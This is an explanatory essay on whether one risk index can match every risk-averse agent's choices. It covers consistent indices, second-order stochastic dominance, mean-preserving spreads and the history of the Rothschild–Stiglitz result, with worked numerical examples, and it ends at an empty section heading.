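# Can one risk index match the choices of every risk-averse agent?

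## What a risk index is and what it would have to match

In economics and decision theory, a risk index is a rule that gives every gamble a single number meant to measure how risky it is. The number depends only on the gamble's possible outcomes and their probabilities, not on who is considering it. But risk-averse people often disagree about which of two gambles is worse, so it is not obvious whose preferences the index should match.

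*An Economic Index of Riskiness* (Aumann and Serrano, 2007) opens with a front-page *New York Times* article of 21 March 2004 on allegations that some state-run pension funds made unduly risky investments on the advice of consultants with a conflict of interest. Aumann and Serrano observe that everyone in finance talks about "risky investments", but the idea is hard to define. With an agreed measure of riskiness, a regulator could set a limit for pension funds, and an adviser could suggest a lower limit to a pensioner than to a young saver.

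Regulators already set limits of this kind. In 2006 Mexico raised the cap on "value at risk" for one class of pension fund from 0.6% to 1.0% of the fund's assets, according to the OECD (2008). Thailand uses the same measure to cap the derivatives exposure of workplace provident funds with complex strategies at 20% of net asset value, according to the OECD's *2024 Survey of Investment Regulation of Pension Providers* (2024). Value at risk at the 95% level is the greatest possible loss, ignoring losses with a probability below 5%.

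Value at risk is objective, but it can miss a large loss. Aumann and Serrano give the example of a gamble that loses $1,000,000 with probability 0.04, loses $1 with probability 0.02 and otherwise gains $100,000. Its 95% value at risk is $1, the same as that of a gamble that loses $1 with probability 0.06 and otherwise gains $100,000, although anybody who likes money would choose the second. It is therefore easy to find an objective number but hard to find one that is also related to what risk-averse people would choose.

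### Gambles and expected utility

In this literature, a gamble is a random change in wealth with known probabilities. When measuring riskiness, economists usually also require that the average change be positive and that a loss be possible. Without a possible loss there is nothing to fear, and no risk-averse person would take a gamble whose average change is zero or negative.

Aumann and Serrano's paper includes two gambles that each have an average gain of 1. Gamble A loses 3 or gains 5 with equal probability. Gamble B loses 1 with probability 7/8 or gains 15 with probability 1/8. A has the larger possible loss, but B has the wider spread, with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 28 against 16 for A. A is therefore riskier when measured by value at risk, while B is riskier when measured by variance.

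The standard theory of choice among gambles is expected utility. An agent has a utility function u, which assigns a number to each level of wealth, and chooses the option with the highest average utility. In *Comparing Risks by Acceptance and Rejection*, Hart (2011) applies this to a single gamble g. An agent with current wealth w accepts g if the average of u(w + g) is greater than u(w), and otherwise rejects it.

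The shape of u determines whether an agent is risk-averse. Suppose an agent has a wealth of 10 and their utility is the natural logarithm of wealth. An even chance of gaining or losing 5 would leave their wealth at 10 on average, but the gain would add 0.41 to their utility and the loss would subtract 0.69. They refuse the gamble because the logarithm is concave, meaning each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before, so a loss changes utility more than an equal gain does. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Attitudes Towards Risk* give the general result that an agent never prefers a gamble to a sure amount equal to the gamble's average if and only if u is concave.

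The same notes define the certainty equivalent of a gamble as the sure level of wealth that the agent finds as good as the gamble. For the even chance of 15 or 5, it is the square root of 15 × 5, or 8.66. The agent would give up 1.34 of average wealth to avoid the uncertainty, an amount economists call the risk premium.

### How averse an agent is

Some concave functions bend more sharply than others, and the usual measure of the bend is absolute risk aversion:

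r(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w)

This is minus the second derivative of utility divided by the first, at wealth w. The scale of utility is arbitrary, so multiplying u by 100 changes no choice, but it makes the second derivative 100 times larger. Dividing by the first derivative cancels that factor.

Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt introduced the measure in the 1960s. *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (Pratt, 2013, a reprint of the 1964 article) relates it to the risk premium, which for small gambles is roughly half the absolute risk aversion times the variance. An agent with logarithmic utility and wealth of 10 has an absolute risk aversion of 0.1, so for an even chance of gaining or losing 1 the formula gives a premium of 0.05, and the exact premium is 0.0501. For the even chance of gaining or losing 5, it gives 1.25, and the exact premium is 1.34. The measure describes the agent's attitude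 near one level of wealth, so the approximation gets less accurate as the stakes grow.

Two utility functions come up often. The first is exponential utility, u(w) = −e^(−αw), where α is a positive constant. Its absolute risk aversion is α at every level of wealth, so economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. Wealth doesn't affect the agent's decision, because e^(−α(w+g)) equals e^(−αw) times e^(−αg), and the first factor is the same whether or not the agent gambles. The agent therefore accepts exactly when the average of e^(−αg) is below 1. For Gamble A and α = 0.1, that average is (e^0.3 + e^(−0.5))/2, or 0.978, so this agent accepts Gamble A at any level of wealth.

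Logarithmic utility, u(w) = log w, works only for positive wealth. Its absolute risk aversion is 1/w, which is 0.1 at a wealth of 10 and 0.01 at a wealth of 100, so richer agents are less averse to a given gamble. With wealth of 5, Gamble A leads to 2 or 10, which is as good as a sure 4.47, so the agent refuses it. With wealth of 10, it leads to 7 or 15, which is as good as a sure 10.25, so the same person accepts it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, some find this falling pattern more plausible than a constant one. Because a person at two levels of wealth can count as two different agents, an "agent" in this field is a utility function together with a level of wealth.

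The table shows what Gambles A and B are worth to four risk-averse agents. A gamble's worth to an agent is the sure change in wealth that the agent finds as good as the gamble.

| Agent | Worth of A | Worth of B | Gambles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, α = 0.1 | +0.22 | +0.05 | both |
| Exponential, α = 0.12 | +0.07 | −0.06 | A only |
| Exponential, α = 1 | −2.31 | −0.87 | neither |
| Logarithmic, wealth 7 | −0.07 | +0.06 | B only |

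The agents with α = 0.1 and α = 0.12 prefer A, and the other two prefer B. The agent with α = 1 would rather take neither gamble, but it prefers B to A because the most it can lose on B is 1.

### Riskiness belongs to the gamble, risk aversion to the person

Aumann and Serrano say that whether someone takes a gamble depends on the gamble, including how risky it is, and on the person, including how averse to risk they are. Arrow and Pratt had measured risk aversion, and Aumann and Serrano set out to measure riskiness. They compare the situation before their paper to one in which people could complain that a film was too long or a room too cold, but had no clocks or thermometers. An index of riskiness, like a thermometer, would give everybody the same reading, and each person would decide how much risk they could stand.

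On this view, riskiness is also distinct from undesirability, since an agent may prefer the riskier of two gambles because its opportunities make up for the risk. Aumann and Serrano add that this can happen even when the two gambles have the same average, since desirability depends on the whole distribution of outcomes.

I find the thermometer comparison less comforting than it looks.

People who dislike heat differ in how much they mind it, but they all choose the cooler of two otherwise identical rooms. By contrast, gambles A and B have the same average, and the four agents in the table disagree about which to choose. Heller and Schreiber (2020) write in *Short-Term Investments and Indices of Risk* that an index's inability to be consistent with the choices of all agents arguably limits its objectiveness, even when it satisfies appealing axioms. This matters to the pension regulator because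 a cap on riskiness is meant to protect the fund's members, and a member who prefers A to B gains nothing from a cap that permits B and forbids A.

### Consistent indices

Heller and Schreiber turn the worry into a definition with three ingredients: a set of agents, a set of gambles, and a decision. They describe the decision by a function f that gives a number to each pair of agent and gamble, with a higher number for a gamble the agent finds more attractive. The decision might be whether to take the gamble at all, or how much money to put into it. A risk index Q is consistent with that decision if, for every agent in the set and every two gambles g and h in the set,

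Q(g) > Q(h) if and only if f(agent, g) < f(agent, h).

In words, the index ranks the gambles exactly as each of the agents does, giving the least attractive gamble the highest number.

Heller and Schreiber observe that a consistent index exists if and only if all the agents in the set rank the gambles in the same way. If every agent's ranking matches the order of Q, then the rankings match each other. Conversely, if the agents all share one ranking, we can take any one of them and set Q(g) = e^(−f(g)), which is positive and falls as the gamble gets more attractive to that agent. This Q orders the gambles correctly for every agent. No formula for Q can work where the agents disagree. For example, if the set includes agents with α = 0.1 and α = 1 and the decision is a choice between A and B, the first agent requires Q(A) < Q(B) and the second requires Q(B) < Q(A).

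Consistency determines only how an index ranks gambles. Any strictly increasing transformation of a consistent index is also consistent, so a regulator could use such an index to set a cutoff between permitted and forbidden gambles, but not to conclude that one gamble is twice as risky as another.

Economists often ask for much less, namely that an index respect second-order stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another in this sense when every risk-averse agent likes it at least as much, and an index respects dominance if it never gives the dominating gamble the higher risk number. The condition applies only when all risk-averse agents agree. Since the four agents split over A and B, an index can respect stochastic dominance whether it ranks A or B as riskier. Aumann and Serrano say that one would expect any reasonable notion of riskiness to meet this condition. Meeting it does not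 make an index consistent, because the index must still order A and B, and either order will go against some of the agents.

A consistent index requires the agents to agree, so one can get such an index by narrowing either the set of agents or the set of gambles. For example, the agents with α = 0.1 and α = 0.12 both prefer A, so an index that makes B riskier is consistent for the two of them. Similarly, everybody who likes money prefers A to a version of A with every outcome lowered by a half, so a consistent index exists for those two gambles.

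Changing the decision can also remove the disagreement over how A compares with B. The agents with α = 0.1 and α = 1 disagree when they must choose between A and B, but if they only accept or reject each gamble, the first accepts both and the second rejects both. Neither treats A differently from B, so an index that gives the two gambles the same number is consistent with both agents.

Finally, the consistency requirement itself can be weakened. Consistency on acceptance fails again if we add the logarithmic agent with wealth of 7, who accepts only B, because this agent's choices require A to be strictly riskier while those of the other two require a tie. Heller and Schreiber define a weaker condition, which they apply to short-term investments. Under weak consistency, if g has a higher risk number than h, no agent may find g strictly more attractive, but an agent may treat the two alike.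 An index that makes A the riskier gamble meets this condition for all three agents. It fails once we add the agent with α = 0.12, who accepts A and rejects B. Only an index that gives A and B the same number is then weakly consistent, and Heller and Schreiber point out that a constant index is weakly consistent with any decision.

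## The ranking that all risk-averse agents share

Risk-averse agents disagree about Gambles A and B, but they all agree about some other pairs. Gamble A loses 3 or gains 5 with equal chances. Replacing the gain of 5 with an even chance of gaining 3 or 7 gives a new gamble, A′, which loses 3 with probability 1/2, gains 3 with probability 1/4 and gains 7 with probability 1/4. Both gambles average 1, but the four agents who were split over A and B all prefer A to A′.

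| Agent | Worth of A | Worth of A′ |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, α = 0.1 | +0.220 | +0.158 |
| Exponential, α = 0.12 | +0.075 | +0.008 |
| Exponential, α = 1 | −2.307 | −2.308 |
| Logarithmic, wealth 7 | −0.072 | −0.120 |

The agent with α = 1 is almost indifferent, because the possible loss of 3 is the same in both gambles and matters far more to this agent than the size of the gain. But this agent still prefers the same gamble as the others, and so would any other risk-averse agent we added to the table. We can show this with a short calculation that doesn't use anyone's utility function.

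### First-order and second-order dominance

The simplest kind of agreement doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. Gamble X first-order stochastically dominates gamble Y if, for every amount t, the chance of getting t or less is no higher under X than under Y. HET Website's *Riskiness* proves that this happens exactly when every agent who likes money finds X at least as good as Y. For example, A dominates the version of A with every outcome lowered by a half.

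A does not dominate A′ in this way. A is less likely than A′ to pay 4 or less (1/2 against 3/4), but more likely to pay 6 or less (1 against 3/4). An agent with convex utility, for whom each further unit of money is worth more than the one before, would choose A′.

We have to leave such agents out to get agreement on A and A′. X second-order stochastically dominates Y if the average of u(X) is at least as high as the average of u(Y) for every increasing concave function u. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, because if everyone who likes money agrees, the risk-averse among them agree too. There are infinitely many such functions, so the definition is hard to apply directly, but it has equivalent forms that need only arithmetic.

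### Checking one threshold at a time

Imagine someone who must repay a debt of t tonight and cares only about how much of it they can pay. Their utility is min(x, t), the smaller of x and t. Each unit of money is worth the same up to t, and anything beyond t is worth nothing. This function is concave, because its slope falls from 1 to 0 at t. The debtor's average utility from a gamble X is

average of min(X, t) = t − gap(X, t)

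where gap(X, t) is the average of max(t − X, 0), the amount by which X falls short of t. The debtor therefore prefers whichever gamble has the smaller gap.

The gap, or average shortfall below t, is also the area under X's cumulative distribution function to the left of t. This function gives, for each amount, the probability of getting that amount or less. An outcome x below t raises its graph by the outcome's probability everywhere between x and t, which adds a strip of width t − x to the area. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński use this identity to describe dominance in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*. X second-order dominates Y exactly when gap(X, t) ≤ gap(Y, t) for every t, which means the area to the left of t is never larger under X's distribution function than under Y's.

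For A and A′ the gaps are as follows.

| Threshold t | −3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap(A, t) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| gap(A′, t) | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

At a threshold of 5, A falls short by 8 half the time, so its average shortfall is 4. A′ falls short by 8 half the time and by 2 a quarter of the time, so its average shortfall is 4.5. A has the smaller average shortfall at this threshold, and the two tie at the others.

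Checking these four thresholds is enough. Abe (2024) explains in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk* that the graph of the gap consists of straight lines that change direction only at possible outcomes, so if the inequality holds at each outcome of either gamble, it also holds in between. Above the highest outcome, the gap is t minus the gamble's average, which is the same for A and A′.

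### Why the thresholds settle the matter for everyone

If the debtors all agree on a ranking, every other risk-averse agent shares it, because one can build any increasing concave utility function by adding up functions of the form min(x, t), each with a positive weight.

Consider the agent with logarithmic utility and wealth of 10. In the choice between A and A′, the only utilities that matter are those of the four possible outcomes, so we can plot these four points and join them with straight lines. The slope is 0.1032 between −3 and 3, 0.0716 between 3 and 5, and 0.0626 between 5 and 7. Apart from a constant, the function with these slopes is

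0.0316 × min(x, 3) + 0.0090 × min(x, 5) + 0.0626 × min(x, 7)

Below 3 all the terms are rising, so the slope is the sum of the weights, 0.1032. Above 3 the term min(x, 3) is flat and the slope falls to 0.0716, and above 5 only the last term is still rising. Each weight is the drop in slope at its threshold, except the last, which is the slope above 5. The slope of a concave function never increases, so none of the weights can be negative.

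The agent's average utility from a gamble is the same weighted sum of the debtors' average utilities. Those averages are equal under A and A′ at thresholds 3 and 7, but 0.5 higher under A at threshold 5. The weight at threshold 5 is 0.0090, so the agent's average utility is higher under A by 0.0090 × 0.5 = 0.0045. Averaging the logarithms directly gives the same result. Another agent would have different weights, but no set of positive weights could give A′ the higher average utility.

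For a smooth utility function, the weight on threshold t is −u″(t). Integrating by parts twice, as in the HET Website's proof, gives

average of u(X) − average of u(Y) = u′(b) × (average of X − average of Y) + ∫ −u″(t) × [gap(Y, t) − gap(X, t)] dt

where b is an amount that neither gamble can exceed and the integral runs up to b. If X has the smaller gap at every threshold then neither term can be negative, so every risk-averse agent likes X at least as much. Conversely, if Y has the smaller gap at some threshold t, the debtor with that threshold prefers Y. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, used the same kinked function for this half of their proof. Someone might object that the debtor doesn't really like money, since amounts above t are worthless to them. Adding a tiny multiple of x to the utility removes the objection without changing the preference.

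The formula also explains why risk-averse agents disagree about other gambles. With exponential utility, the weight on a threshold t is proportional to e^(−αt). An agent with α = 1 gives a threshold of −3 about 400 times as much weight as a threshold of 3, while an agent with α = 0.1 gives it less than twice as much. When one gamble has the smaller gap at low thresholds and the other at high thresholds, as with A and B, an agent's preference depends on the weights. One gamble second-order dominates another when the ranking is the same for all weights.

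### Comparing the worst cases

One can also fix a probability p, rather than a threshold, and compare the gambles' average outcomes in the worst fraction p of cases. In the worst half of cases, A and A′ both lose 3. The worst three-quarters of cases for A include the loss of 3, which has probability 1/2, and half of the 1/2 probability of gaining 5, so the average is (−3 × 1/2 + 5 × 1/4) / (3/4), or −1/3. For A′, the worst three-quarters include the loss of 3 and the gain of 3, so the average is −1. Over all cases, both gambles average 1.

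X second-order dominates Y exactly when X's average over the worst fraction p is at least as high as Y's for every p from 0 to 1. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński derive this from a formula connecting the worst-case averages to the gaps:

p × (average over the worst fraction p) = the largest value, over all t, of p × t − gap(X, t)

With p = 3/4, the largest value for A is 3.75 − 4 = −0.25, at t = 5, which is 3/4 of −1/3. Lowering the gap at every threshold can only raise the right-hand side, so a gamble with smaller gaps has better worst-case averages. A similar formula recovers the gaps from these averages, so a gamble with better worst-case averages also has smaller gaps.

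*Four notions of mean preserving increase in risk* (Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson, 2004) gives a geometric version. If we draw the graph of the gap and slide a line of slope p up from below until it touches the graph, the line crosses the horizontal axis at the average outcome in the worst fraction p of cases. Economists who study inequality make the same comparison with incomes, using the Lorenz curve. Risk managers call this average of the worst cases, with its sign reversed, expected shortfall.

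### Spreads and noise

The remaining equivalent form describes how to turn the better gamble into the worse one. A mean-preserving spread moves probability from one outcome to a lower and a higher outcome, in proportions that leave the average unchanged. Changing A to A′ is one such spread, since it moves the 1/2 probability of gaining 5 to gains of 3 and 7.

One can also think of A′ as A plus noise. If A comes out at −3, the noise is zero, and if it comes out at 5, a coin toss adds or subtracts 2. The noise must average zero given each outcome of A. Rothschild and Stiglitz note that this is a stronger condition than zero correlation between the noise and the outcome, a distinction Arthur Goldberger pointed out to them.

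Noise of this kind is bad for every risk-averse agent. Whatever the outcome of the original gamble, the agent then faces a further gamble with an average of zero, and under a concave utility function that is no better than facing no further gamble.

It is harder to prove the other direction, that some sequence of spreads leads from X to Y whenever X dominates Y and their averages are equal. Abe gives a procedure for gambles with finitely many outcomes. Going up from the lowest outcome, it finds the first one with more probability under Y than under X, then the first with less, then the next with more. It moves probability from the middle outcome to the outer two, keeping the average fixed, until one of the three matches its probability under Y. It then repeats these steps with the new gamble in place of X.

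With A and A′ the three outcomes are 3, 5 and 7, and one step is enough. One of Abe's examples, in which each gamble has four possible prizes, takes four steps. Because X dominates, there are always three outcomes in the right order. For instance, if X gave more probability to the lowest outcome on which the gambles differ, X would have the larger gap just above that outcome, which dominance rules out.

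If the averages differ, we may also need to lower some outcomes. For example, replacing the gain of 5 in Gamble A with an even chance of 2 or 7 amounts to lowering it to 4.5 and then spreading it by 2.5 in each direction. Chateauneuf and colleagues credit Peter Diamond and Joseph Stiglitz with the general result that spreads which preserve or reduce the average generate all of second-order dominance. So a dominated gamble may be no more variable than the one that dominates it and simply pay less, as when every outcome of A is lowered by 0.5.

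### Where the results came from

Three pairs of economists reached these results at about the same time, and Grant and Quiggin (2005) write that the three pairs derived the condition independently. Hanoch and Levy published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 1969, and Hadar and Russell's *Rules for Ordering Uncertain Prospects* (1969) appeared in the *American Economic Review* the same year. Rothschild and Stiglitz's article appeared in 1970, but they had presented versions of it at symposiums in November 1967 and November 1968 and circulated it in May 1969 as a discussion paper, *Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1969).

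Mathematicians found this ordering before economists did. Chateauneuf and colleagues trace it to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, whose book *Inequalities* dates from 1934, and credit Strassen with generalising it. Rothschild and Stiglitz acknowledged in 1972 that parts of their theorem were already in the mathematical literature. According to Haim Levy's 1992 survey, *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, people used stochastic dominance in various forms as early as 1932, but began to develop and apply it extensively in economics, finance and other fields only in 1969–1970.

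The 1970 proof contained a mistake in the step that builds the worse gamble from the better one. Rothschild and Stiglitz had defined a spread using four outcomes. It takes probability from two outcomes in the middle and moves it further down from the lower one and further up from the upper one, in amounts that keep the average the same. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992), in *Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread*, traced the mistake to one strict inequality that should have allowed equality, and proposed the three-outcome spread instead.

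The old definition fails for A and A′, because no sequence of four-outcome spreads leads from A to A′ even though A dominates A′. A has only two outcomes, −3 and 5, so a four-outcome spread would have to take some probability from each and move the part taken from −3 to a larger loss. A′ has no loss larger than 3, and later spreads cannot undo earlier ones. The defect is technical, since if A's gain were split between 4.99 and 5.01, a four-outcome spread could move it to 3 and 7.

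In *The Story of "Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread"* (2019), Rasmusen recalls that Rothschild replied to the correction by agreeing that there was "a glitch in our proof". The *Journal of Economic Theory*, which had published the original article, rejected the note on the grounds that it didn't publish corrections. In 1997 the same journal published *A Comment on Rothschild and Stiglitz's "Increasing Risk"*, in which Leshno, Levy and Spector modified the definition of a spread and reported that all of the original conclusions still held. Petrakis and Rasmusen sent in a comment on that comment, and the editor, Karl Shell, replied that their point was correct but did not merit publication. His letter appears on *Rasmusen's Mean-Preserving-Spread Story Page* (Rasmusen, 2000).

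Neither repair was quite right. Rasmusen and Petrakis had argued that the two kinds of spread were equivalent, because any three-outcome spread can be written as the sum of two four-outcome spreads. But they also noted that the intermediate step might involve negative probabilities, which a gamble can't have. Abe, Deb and Seo (2011) showed in *Rothschild and Stiglitz's mean preserving* that the claim about four-outcome spreads is false and that the theorem holds with three-outcome spreads. The ranking itself was unaffected. With the corrected definition, unanimity among risk-averse agents, the comparison of areas, and the construction by spreads or noise are all equivalent.

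### Why variance gives a different ranking

Rothschild and Stiglitz began with four plausible definitions of when one random variable, X, is more variable than another, Y. X might be Y plus noise, be worse than Y for every risk-averse agent, have more weight in its tails, or have a greater variance. Their main result was that the first three definitions give the same ranking, while variance gives a different one.

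Variance agrees with the ranking in only one direction. If two gambles have the same average, the dominating one can't have the higher variance, because −x² is concave and every concave function has at least as high an average under the dominating gamble. A has a variance of 16 and A′ has a variance of 18. But a lower variance doesn't imply dominance. A's variance is also well below B's, yet two of the four agents prefer B.

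For two gambles with the same average, the difference in variance is twice the area between the graphs of their gaps, with the area counted as negative where the order reverses. For A and A′, this area is a triangle from 3 to 7 with height 0.5, so it equals 1 and the variances differ by 2. For A and B, the net area is 6 and the variances differ by 12, even though B has the smaller gap at some thresholds. Variance therefore ranks A and B but dominance does not, because dominance requires one gamble's gap to be no larger than the other's at every threshold.

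Adding up the gaps in this way gives every threshold the same weight. An agent who does that has a constant u″, and therefore a quadratic utility function. Rothschild and Stiglitz state that only quadratic utility always ranks equal-average gambles in the same order as variance does. Quadratic utility is a strange model of a cautious person because its absolute risk aversion rises with wealth, so the agent becomes more reluctant to take a given small gamble as they get richer. Beyond some level of wealth, more money also makes them worse off.

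When the averages differ, even the one-way connection fails. A gamble with a 50% chance of gaining 10 and a 50% chance of gaining nothing dominates a sure gain of nothing, but has the higher variance. Variance works for some restricted families of gambles, such as shifted and stretched copies of one another, though Rothschild and Stiglitz considered the known restrictions very severe.

They also admitted that nobody can prove one definition of risk better than another, but added that this was "not a license for agnosticism or the suspension of judgment". Their case for the new definition rested partly on the agreement between several natural ideas and partly on its usefulness. They acknowledged that variance has the practical advantage of ranking any two gambles with the same average, whereas their ordering leaves some of these pairs unranked.

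### Agents who do not maximise expected utility

A mean-preserving spread is defined without a utility function, so one can ask whether somebody dislikes spreads without assuming that they maximise expected utility. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) turns this into an experimental test. It also argues that the widely used Holt–Laury task is unfit to test for risk aversion, because the many "risk-averse" choices it produces come from assuming the wrong formula for utility.

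*Risk-Aversion Concepts in Expected- and Non-Expected-Utility Models* (Cohen, 1995) distinguishes two meanings of risk aversion. An agent is weakly risk-averse if they never prefer a gamble to a sure amount equal to its average. An agent is strongly risk-averse if they never prefer a mean-preserving spread of a gamble to the gamble itself. Strong aversion implies weak aversion, because every gamble is a mean-preserving spread of its own average. Under expected utility the two are equivalent, since each holds exactly when the utility function is concave, but in other theories an agent can be weakly risk-averse without being strongly risk-averse.

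The best-known alternative is rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982. In its simplest version, due to Menahem Yaari, utility is just money but the agent distorts probabilities. The agent counts the worst outcome in full, and multiplies each step up from there by f(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that far. The function f increases from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1. For our two gambles this gives

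value of A = −3 + 8 × f(1/2)

value of A′ = −3 + 6 × f(1/2) + 4 × f(1/4)

Suppose that f(1/4) = 0.25 and f(1/2) = 0.4, and that straight lines join these points to each other and to the endpoints of f. Then A is worth 0.2 and A′ is worth 0.4. This agent prefers a sure 1 to either gamble, and is weakly risk-averse, because an agent in Yaari's model is weakly risk-averse whenever f(p) never exceeds p. But this agent prefers A′ to A, while every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser chooses A.

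The reversal happens because the agent underweights a probability of 1/2 but not a probability of 1/4, which makes the small chance of gaining 7 comparatively attractive. Strong aversion rules this out. In Yaari's version, strong aversion requires f to be convex, and Cohen reports that in the general rank-dependent theory it requires both a convex f and concave utility. With the convex function f(p) = p², for example, A is worth −1 and A′ is worth −1.25.

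Many agents who do not maximize expected utility also follow the shared ranking. Any agent who dislikes every mean-preserving spread follows it when the gambles have equal averages. If the agent also likes money and has consistent preferences, they follow it when the averages differ, because lowering outcomes and spreading them out turns the better gamble into the worse one. Agents who are only weakly risk-averse need not follow it at all.

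It is debatable how much weight to give the preferences of weakly risk-averse people. Cohen describes an example by Landsberger and Meilijson in which one gamble wins or loses 1,000 with probability 0.498 each, wins or loses 2 million with probability 0.001 each, and otherwise pays nothing. The alternative wins or loses 2 million with probability 0.002 each and otherwise pays nothing. The alternative is a spread of the first gamble, yet it moves more than 99% of the probability to the average. Cohen thinks that many weakly risk-averse people would choose it. They might, but it also doubles the chance of losing 2 million, and people who noticed this might well change their minds.

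Quiggin proposed a narrower kind of spread, the monotone spread, that avoids such cases. It never brings any two outcomes closer together when we line up the two gambles from worst to best. Replacing A with an even chance of losing 5 or gaining 7 is a monotone spread, and all of Yaari's weakly risk-averse agents like A at least as much as the result. The change from A to A′ is not a monotone spread, because the loss of 3 and part of the gain end up 6 apart instead of 8. The ranking that all these weakly risk-averse agents share is therefore narrower than second-order dominance.

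## Why most pairs of gambles are left unranked

The comparisons that rank A above A′ do not rank Gambles A and B. The table shows each gamble's average outcome over the worst fraction p of cases.

| Worst fraction p | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −1 | −0.33 | +0.43 | +1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

B loses 1 in its worst 7/8 of cases, so its average stays at −1 until p reaches 7/8. A's average is −3 up to p = 1/2. Beyond that, the gains of 5 raise it to 5 − 4/p, which reaches −1 at p = 2/3. B is better when p is below 2/3, and A is better above it until their averages meet at p = 1. Neither gamble dominates, because dominance requires one to be at least as good at every p.

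The threshold test fails in the same way. A's average shortfall is (t + 3)/2 for thresholds between −3 and 5, and B's is 7(t + 1)/8 for thresholds between −1 and 15. The two are equal at t = 5/3. A debtor who owes 1 prefers B, whose average shortfall is 1.75 against A's 2, while a debtor who owes 5 prefers A, whose average shortfall is 4 against B's 5.25.

Agents with constant absolute risk aversion split at a single point. Such an agent is indifferent between A and B when

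4e^(3α) + 4e^(−5α) = 7e^α + e^(−15α)

which holds at α ≈ 0.171. Agents with a lower α prefer A and those with a higher α prefer B. There is only one switch, because raising α moves weight from thresholds above 5/3, where A does better, to thresholds below 5/3, where B does better. A logarithmic agent switches too, preferring B at wealth below about 9.3 and A above it, so the same person can change sides by getting richer.

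The shared ranking still places A and B between two other gambles. The first loses 1 with probability 2/3 and gains 5 with probability 1/3. At every p, its average over the worst cases equals the better of A's and B's, so every risk-averse agent likes it at least as much as either. The second loses 3 with probability 1/2, gains 5/3 with probability 3/8 and gains 15 with probability 1/8. At every threshold, its shortfall equals the larger of A's and B's, so every risk-averse agent likes A and B at least as much as this gamble. Bisi, Cunden and colleagues (2026) show in *Extreme value statistics for majorisation partial orders* that such a closest pair of bounds always exists for gambles with the same number of equally likely outcomes and the same average. Agents disagree only about the order of A and B between the bounds.

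### What a dominating gamble must have

Dominance requires the agreement of agents with very different concerns, and looking at the two extremes gives quick tests.

Agents at one extreme are almost indifferent to risk. For small α, an exponential agent values a gamble at roughly its average minus α/2 times its variance. The second term vanishes as α approaches zero, so if Y has a higher average than X, some agent prefers Y. X can therefore dominate Y only if its average is at least as high. Suppose a third gamble loses 0.1 or gains 2 with equal chances. Its average is 0.95, slightly below A's, but it avoids A's loss of 3, so most people would probably take it over A. An exponential agent with α = 0.005 still prefers A, valuing it at 0.960 and the safer gamble at 0.947. Exponential agents prefer the safer gamble once α exceeds about 0.0067, so the pair is left unranked.

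At the other extreme, some agents care about little except the worst outcome. If a gamble's lowest outcome is m and has probability q, then the average of e^(−αg) is at least q × e^(−αm), so an exponential agent values the gamble at no more than m + ln(1/q)/α. The agent also values it at no less than m, so for large α the value is close to m. Even at α = 1, the upper limit for A, −3 + 0.69 = −2.31, matches the agent's valuation to two decimal places. The dominating gamble must therefore have at least as high a minimum, and if the minimums are equal, it must not give the minimum a higher probability.

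Caballé and Esteban (2002), in *Stochastic Dominance and Absolute Risk Aversion*, make the same point by comparing dominance with the max-min criterion, which prefers the gamble with the better worst outcome and breaks ties by comparing the distributions further up. That criterion ranks any two different gambles with finitely many outcomes. Dominance requires unanimity, including among agents who follow the max-min criterion, so it can only agree with the max-min ranking or leave the gambles unranked.

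These two tests show that no gamble with a positive average and a possible loss can be ranked against its own double. Doubling A gives a gamble that loses 6 or gains 10. A cannot dominate the doubled gamble because A's average is lower, as Hart points out for gambles in general. The doubled gamble cannot dominate A because its minimum is lower. An agent with α = 0.01 prefers the doubled gamble, valuing A at about 0.92 and the double at about 1.68, while an agent with α = 1 prefers A, valuing them at about −2.31 and −5.31. The same reasoning works for any multiple above 1, so the shared ranking cannot determine how much of a given risky asset to hold. More generally, it leaves two gambles unranked whenever the one with the higher average also has the lower minimum, which is usually the case in investment.

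When two gambles have equal averages, comparing the averages can't rule out either one as dominant. But the dominating gamble still can't have the higher variance or the lower minimum. B has the higher minimum and A has the lower variance, so neither dominates the other.

Passing these tests doesn't guarantee dominance, but when two gambles have equal averages, we can often tell whether one dominates by counting how many times the graphs of their cumulative distribution functions cross. Caballé and Esteban prove that the graphs of an unranked pair with equal averages must cross at least twice. The difference between the two gambles' gaps is the running area between the graphs, which starts and ends at zero. If the graphs cross only once, this area moves away from zero and returns without changing sign, so one gamble dominates, as with A and A′.

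A pair with exactly two crossings is never ranked. Suppose the difference rises, falls and rises again. The first rise makes it positive, and it must then fall below zero to finish at zero on the last rise. A and B, which cross at −1 and 5, are therefore unranked. With three or more crossings, whether the pair is ranked depends on the sizes of the areas.

### One kind of dissenter is enough

Two gambles can have the same average and variance without either dominating the other. For example, one gamble has three equally likely outcomes of −2, 1 and 1, and another has three equally likely outcomes of −1, −1 and 2. Both have an average of zero and a variance of 2. The gamble with two losses is better in the worst third of cases, where it gives −1 rather than −2, but the gamble with one loss is better over the worst two-thirds, where it averages −0.5 rather than −1. Adding 0.5 to every outcome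 would make both averages positive without changing the comparison.

All exponential agents nevertheless prefer the gamble that gives −1, −1 and 2, because its average of e^(−αg) is lower than the other's at every positive α. Caballé and Esteban cite a result that extends such agreement to every utility function whose derivatives alternate in sign (positive, negative, positive and so on). These include the logarithm and most of the utility functions economists use in applied work.

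The debtor who owes 1 disagrees, because the average shortfall is 1 for the gamble that gives −2, 1 and 1, and 4/3 for the other. This debtor is no better off receiving 2 than 1, and so prefers the gamble with a 2/3 chance of paying in full. Second-order dominance requires all risk-averse agents to agree, so this disagreement leaves the pair unranked.

### How many pairs are unranked

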